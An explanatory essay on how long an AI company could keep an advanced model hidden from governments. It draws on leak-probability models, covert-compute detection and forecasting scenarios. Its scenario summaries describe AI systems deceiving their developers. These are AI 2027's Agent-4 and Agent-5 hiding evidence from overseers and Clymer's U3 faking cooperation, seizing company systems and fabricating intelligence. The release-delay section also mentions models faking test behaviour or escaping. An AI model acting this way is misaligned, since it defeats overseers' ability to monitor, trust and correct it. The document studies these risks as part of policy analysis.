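As with corporate fraud, the known cases of secret state programmes leave out any that were never discovered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the public would not know about nuclear weapons work that a state had hidden well enough. It gives reasons to think such cases are rare, including that a weapon deters only those who know about it and that new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Neither reason applies well to a model that a company uses for research.

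### How does the number of people affect the risk?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned the idea that large groups can't keep secrets into a formula. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have come to light long ago. He assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance each year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident:

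chance of exposure after t years = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of people who know, and p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year. Grimes estimated p from three scandals by assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million (4.09 × 10⁻⁶), comes from the NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The highest, about 245 in a million, comes from the FBI's use of unreliable forensic methods, which a staff scientist exposed.

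If 5,000 people at a company know about a model, the chance of exposure within a year is 2% at the low rate and 51% at the high rate. Over two months, the typical internal lead in early 2026, the chance is 0.3% at the low rate and 11% at the high rate. If only 50 people know, the chance within a year is 1.2% even at the high rate.

The low rate is probably much too low. For the NSA case, Grimes counted all of the agency's roughly 30,000 staff as knowing about the surveillance, which he says overstates the number. He did this to be as generous as possible to conspiracy theorists. If 1,000 people knew, each person's leak rate would be 30 times higher, and the yearly risk for the company of 5,000 would rise from 2% to 37%. Grimes also accepts that using only exposed secrets could make his estimates too high.

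The formula also limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63%, even if a million people know, because the part in square brackets can never exceed 1. The more usual formula, 1 − e^(−pNt), has no such limit. With it, the company of 5,000 has a 71% risk at the high rate and still 2% at the low one.

### Why do AI companies leak more than the low estimate?

At the low rate, two companies of 5,000 people, each with one secret, would have a leak about once every 24 years on average. Unannounced models at OpenAI or Anthropic came to light at least six times in three years. At the high rate, there would be about seven leaks in that time, which is much closer to the actual record, although OpenAI and Anthropic both had far fewer than 5,000 employees for part of the period.

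Some of the difference comes from what counts as a leak. Grimes counts only disclosures that end the secret, as Snowden's documents did, while several of the AI leaks were only rumours or revealed only a code name. Other AI leaks happened only because a release was near. A company also usually has more than one unannounced project that can leak.

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility": a secret is hard to keep when people risk little and gain a lot by betraying it. An NSA contractor who leaks may go to prison or live in exile for life. An AI researcher who hints to a friend about a new model risks losing a job, but a rival might offer another. Reporters and investors are also eager to hear about new models.

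Another weakness of Grimes's model is its constant leak rate. A later version, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes leaks as memoryless, so a secret that has lasted a year is as likely to come out in the next month as it was in its first. An AI company's risk of a leak would probably change as its AI system improved. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on AI systems that rapidly build better ones, notes the objection that leaks become more likely as the development becomes more important and more people hear of it.

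### What if officials have several ways to find out?

Grimes's formula covers only people inside the secret, so it would have missed the road tests that caught Volkswagen. A government could learn about a hidden model in several ways, for example from company reports, an auditor, computing records, unusual results or an employee. Suppose that each of these five channels has a 5% chance of revealing the model in any month, and that they are independent. The secret then has to survive 30 separate risks in six months:

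0.95^(5 × 6) = 0.95^30 ≈ 21%

So there is a 79% chance that officials find out within six months. Now suppose that all five channels depend on one source, such as the company's own list of its models. If the list omits the model, all five fail together, and they are worth no more than a single channel:

0.95^6 ≈ 74%

The secret is now more likely than not to survive for a year. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often any of these channels would reveal a hidden model, and changing them changes the result a lot. If five independent channels each have a 1% chance of revealing the secret in a given month, the chance of it surviving six months is again about 74%, but it falls to 4% if each channel's monthly chance is 10%.

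Many of the real channels share a source, the company itself. It writes its own risk summaries, keeps the computing logs that an auditor reads and chooses which model to give a government tester. Its power use and its employees' consciences are harder to control, so a reliable way for staff to report could help more than another form for the company to fill in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same logic to states. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state that defeats one still has to get past the others.

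### How soon would anyone find a covert AI project?

Most published estimates concern secret projects by states, and they give more information about how large a hidden project could be than about how long it could stay hidden. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask what size of data centre a foreign government could find if an international agreement restricted AI. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

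They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw roughly 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to disguise them. Such a site needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. An automated classifier that searched satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole installation fits in a shipping container.

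Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out disguised sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A state could try to avoid large sites by spreading the work over many small ones. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, estimates that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. It argues that the state could not be sure every technician would keep the network secret.

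*AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, offers the closest thing to a time estimate. Its forecasters estimate that if China began a year before the deal, it could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They think a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found by 2040, roughly a decade after the deal. They are much less sure how soon it would be found, and some of the team disagreed about how to model this.

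Nuclear inspectors have more experience. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites International Atomic Energy Agency assessments that the probability of detecting a covert weapons effort is about 90%. The agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year, because a state needs longer to turn low-enriched uranium into a bomb. A rule for AI could likewise base its detection deadlines on a system's capability.

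### What changes when the observer is the company's own government?

A government has far better access at home than abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellites can photograph any country, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and monitoring its electricity use requires help from its utilities. American officials can arrange both in the United States.

However, much of this access is for finding hidden sites, which is little help with an American company that can run an undisclosed model on its entire fleet without hiding the chips. A secret state project must hide its chips, and this limits what it can do. The hidden project in *AI 2040*, for example, has about one four-hundredth of the world's AI compute.

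*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether AI developers are obeying limits on research, and treats the search for covert projects separately from the monitoring of known organisations and their declared chips. A large American developer is a known organisation, so officials would depend more on people and records than on satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews, as highly feasible and says they could be in place in less than a year.

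The larger difference is in the motive to look. Estimates for covert state projects assume that an agreement bans the work and that a rival is searching hard for violations. A company's own government may have no ban to enforce and no reason to be suspicious. The EPA could have tested Volkswagen's cars on the road years before a university did, and it could have demanded DuPont's studies long before Bilott sent them.

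Foreign governments may be looking harder than Washington for American companies' hidden systems. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the largest cyber-espionage organisations have more than 1,000 staff, can spend years on one target, and recruit people at every level of the organisation they are attacking. Such a service could learn about an American company's best model before Washington did, and it would also have good reason to keep the model secret.

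## What do scenarios of rapid AI progress assume the government knows?

Several forecasters and researchers have described in detail how AI systems could take over most AI research and then improve very quickly. They often assume that the company tells a few senior officials about its best system. Their accounts differ on who else knows, whether the officials understand what they are told, and whether they have time to act.

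### Would intelligence agencies notice the leading project?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected the major intelligence agencies to start watching AI researchers once prestigious scientists widely believed that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, might be close. He didn't say when this would happen. A state could then promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes this passage and thinks Bostrom expected too much of governments.

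Bostrom argued that an agency that only wanted to track the leading project could concentrate on the few projects with the most resources. But he thought it could still miss one, because a company could disguise the work as ordinary software development, some breakthroughs come without warning, and officials may be too rigid to see what a development means. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within hours or days, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late.

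Bostrom thought AI research was hard to monitor because it needed little more than a personal computer. Frontier training now needs a large data centre, so agencies can find the leading projects more easily than he expected. His argument therefore depends mainly on whether officials pay attention and can understand what they find.

### A government that wakes up suddenly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI fired over alleged leaks in 2024, was more confident. He predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people.

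In the chapter *IV. The Project*, the government seems "asleep at the wheel" until a couple more leaps in capability, each as large as those of 2023, make it obvious that AGI is near. Officials then take charge, and the leading companies merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are in the original). Once the state runs the work, a company has little left to hide from the president, although Congress and the public might know less than before.

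Officials in this account learn about AI mostly as everyone else does, by seeing what new models can do. If a company held back its best models, the government might take much longer to recognize how capable AI had become. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's dates. Even if the dates are right, officials might not see the leaps in capability.

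### Who knows what in *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what officials know. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds models called Agent-1 to Agent-5, and each does a larger share of the research on its successor.

| Month in 2027 | Who learns | How | What follows |
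|---|---|---|---|
| January | About 50 federal officials | They belong to the small group with full knowledge of Agent-2 | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research |
| February | The National Security Council and the Defense Department | OpenBrain presents Agent-2, then reports that China has stolen it | The president tightens security but rejects nationalisation for now |
| May | The president and his advisers | A briefing on an early Agent-3 | OpenBrain's staff need security clearances |
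| August | The White House grasps how fast research is moving | Months of rapid progress | Officials wiretap staff and plan how to seize rivals' data centres |
| October | Congress, the public and allied governments | A whistleblower gives a memo about Agent-4 to The New York Times | Congress issues subpoenas, and officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain |

OpenBrain tells the executive branch because only that branch can stop the company, and because officials might find out anyway and be annoyed. In the scenario's footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the White House can reduce bureaucratic obstacles, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. OpenBrain has less reason to tell Congress or the courts, which they describe as slow, divided and uninformed.

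In AI 2027, the people who know about Agent-2 include 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, CISA and the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Several members of the project are spying for China, some under duress, so the Chinese government knows about Agent-2 long before Congress does.

In the scenario AI 2027, Britain's AI Security Institute learns nothing about OpenBrain's best models. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment, but the agreement covered only external deployment, and OpenBrain uses its best models internally. The EU also falls behind, because OpenBrain has not deployed those models there.

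The scenario also depends on the loyalty of OpenBrain's staff. When the government introduces security clearances, some employees sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs because managers fear they will become whistleblowers. Someone still leaks a memo describing evidence that Agent-4 is working against its developers. Congress had not heard this from the officials who already knew about OpenBrain's models.

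A reporting delay leaves officials further behind as research speeds up. In January, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. AI raises the pace to 10 times normal in June and about 50 times in September. An official who hears a month late therefore misses the equivalent of three months of normal progress in January, ten months in June and more than four years in September. Agent-4 appears in September, and its successor, Agent-5, is running inside the company in November. A company could send California one quarterly summary before Agent-4 existed and the next after Agent-5 had replaced it.

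### Why does the same information lead to two endings?

Both endings of *AI 2027* begin with the oversight committee hearing the evidence against Agent-4. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. By December, cabinet members and the most powerful members of Congress talk to Agent-5 directly, but they don't know what it is trying to achieve.

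In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company shuts the model down and builds one whose reasoning people can read.

The endings differ because two committee members vote the other way. Without the leaked memo and the researchers' briefing, officials would have no choice to make, but they can still choose badly when they know the facts.

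Few people know much even in the better ending. A committee of company executives and officials, including the president, can read everyone's conversations with the AI. During the 2028 campaign, the vice president gives voters few details about the committee and says Congress would be too slow to control the AI. The committee gives both parties equal access to the AI's advice, partly because its members fear that someone would expose an unfair arrangement.

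### What if the company doesn't know either?

A company could also give officials an honest report that is wrong. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagines a model called U3 that automates its developer's research. Its thinking is hard to interpret and some people are worried, but competition keeps the project going. U3 pretends to cooperate while secretly developing its own goals, then covertly takes control of the company's systems. It later helps start a war using fabricated intelligence. Clymer is a safety researcher at Redwood Research, according to *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the story.

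A law requiring full disclosure would not solve this problem. The company could tell officials everything it believed about U3, including that the model seemed loyal, and still mislead them. An auditor who relied on the company's logs could also be misled once U3 controlled the computers that stored them. A worried employee could report a suspicion but might have no proof.

Clymer's story requires a model that can deceive its testers for a long time. Employees told Axios in November 2026 about false reasoning by models, which lends this some support, but the employees knew about it because researchers had caught the models.

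### Can states see each other's projects well enough to deter them?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that states know much more. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, through cyberattacks at first and by bombing data centres as a last resort. Each state would know this and therefore hold back.

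As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, MAIM works only if states can detect a rival's attempt as well as deter it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* accepts that states have a strong incentive to watch each other. It says the United States has followed Chinese AI closely for years, and China presumably watches OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

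But states can't always see the projects they want to monitor. A satellite can photograph a new data centre but not a better training method that runs on existing chips. A state that misses a rival's breakthrough has no reason to make a threat, and one that mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for superintelligence might attack needlessly.

Deterrence would also be less reliable if an American company hid its best model from Washington. If Chinese spies found the model and Beijing threatened to sabotage it, the president could not order the company to stop work he had never heard of, and might take the threat for a bluff. An attack would then look unprovoked. MAIM therefore works best when each government knows at least as much about its own companies as its rivals do.

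In the *AI 2027* scenario, the US president authorises cyberattacks on the leading Chinese AI project after China steals Agent-2. American officials know where the project's main data centre is, but China has disconnected it from outside networks, and the attacks do little immediate damage.

### Does delaying a release leave society less informed?

Governments and companies often respond to a dangerous model by delaying its release. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay by a writer at the AI Futures Project, argues against doing this unless the company also slows development and internal use. The essay dates from about four months after Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and its writer calls the recommendation tentative. The central argument has four steps:

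1. A company uses a model internally to build a more capable one.
2. If the first model has goals that its developers did not intend, it can pass them on to its successor.
3. The successor may be able to fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre anyone who wants to delay its release, or escape.
4. A safety check just before release may therefore come too late, because the dangerous decision was to let the first model do the research.

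A longer delay before release widens the gap between what insiders and everyone else know about AI. The writer thinks this makes it harder for society to react and concentrates power in the company. Giving access to selected partners helps a little but loses most of the benefit of a full release, which reveals more about what a model can do. For example, the weakness in Anthropic's safeguards that led to the June 2026 export controls emerged only after a release.

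However, people can sometimes learn that a model exists even when its release is delayed. Anthropic announced Mythos and published its test scores about six weeks after its staff began using it. Officials can also test a model that the public can't use. Requiring companies to report internal models in confidence would inform the government without a release, but it would do little for outside researchers or voters.

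There are two main objections to early release. Criminals or terrorists could misuse the model, and the writer agrees that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term. But a release also lets defenders prepare, so the effect over several years is less clear. Rivals could also use the model to speed up their own AI research, which the writer considers plausibly the largest drawback. A company could try to block that use, as Anthropic has begun to do.

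The essay suggests that rules such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act could do more harm than good if they delay releases but don't restrict internal use. It proposes that companies release each model that is close to automating AI research before using it for their own research. This would remove much of the lead that internal models have over public ones, but companies would have to give up their head start over competitors.

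### How do the scenarios compare with events up to December 2026?

*AI 2027* has been mostly right about whom companies tell first. Anthropic let intelligence officials test Mythos, and AI companies took their cryptography discoveries to federal agencies. Protect Democracy says Congress has not seen the framework that governs federal testing of new models.

The scenario's estimate of how much AI would speed up research also looks reasonable. By January 2027, the latest Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, so this raises the overall pace to about 1.5 times normal. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, though the comparison is rough because that figure includes some acceleration that AI did not cause.

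Events have not supported the assumption of a single dominant company. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of the year, and it retells the story with two strong rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. That would make a secret less useful, since officials who missed OpenBrain's best model might soon see something similar elsewhere. But a reader's comment on the version posted to the forum LessWrong points out that the scenario also assumes the US government acts competently.

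Outsiders also know more than *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, external evaluators get one week with a weaker version of Agent-3 before its release, and the public first hears about Agent-4 from a leak in October 2027. In reality, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, and by November 2026 the public knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger unreleased models.

The government has been more active than Aschenbrenner's account of an inattentive state suggests, but it has not taken over AI development. It restricted Anthropic's models in June, created the Super Intelligence Force in October and relied on a voluntary accord for most other purposes. Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project by 2028, which could still happen. Bostrom was right that intelligence agencies would take an interest, though the NSA's known tests require the companies' consent.

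Some predictions are not yet due. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and AI automates all coding in March. Clymer's two-year scenario began in early 2025 and was nearly over by December 2026 without the war he describes. That counts against his dates, but it doesn't show whether a later model could deceive its developers. MAIM is especially hard to test, because if the threat of sabotage worked, there would be no attack to observe.

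### What can a scenario show?

A scenario can show how each event in a sequence could plausibly lead to the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Working through the steps helps reveal gaps that are easy to miss in a list of rules, such as Britain losing access because of how a contract defines deployment. Readers can also change one assumption, such as the length of the lead, and see what else would have to change.

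A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Adding detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to happen as written.

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their forecast, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. They also thought the changes they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. A year of events could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, and five years would give Congress time to hold hearings and pass a law.

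A scenario can also change what officials know. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Officials who have read about OpenBrain may ask a real company earlier whether it has a stronger model, which would make the scenario less likely.
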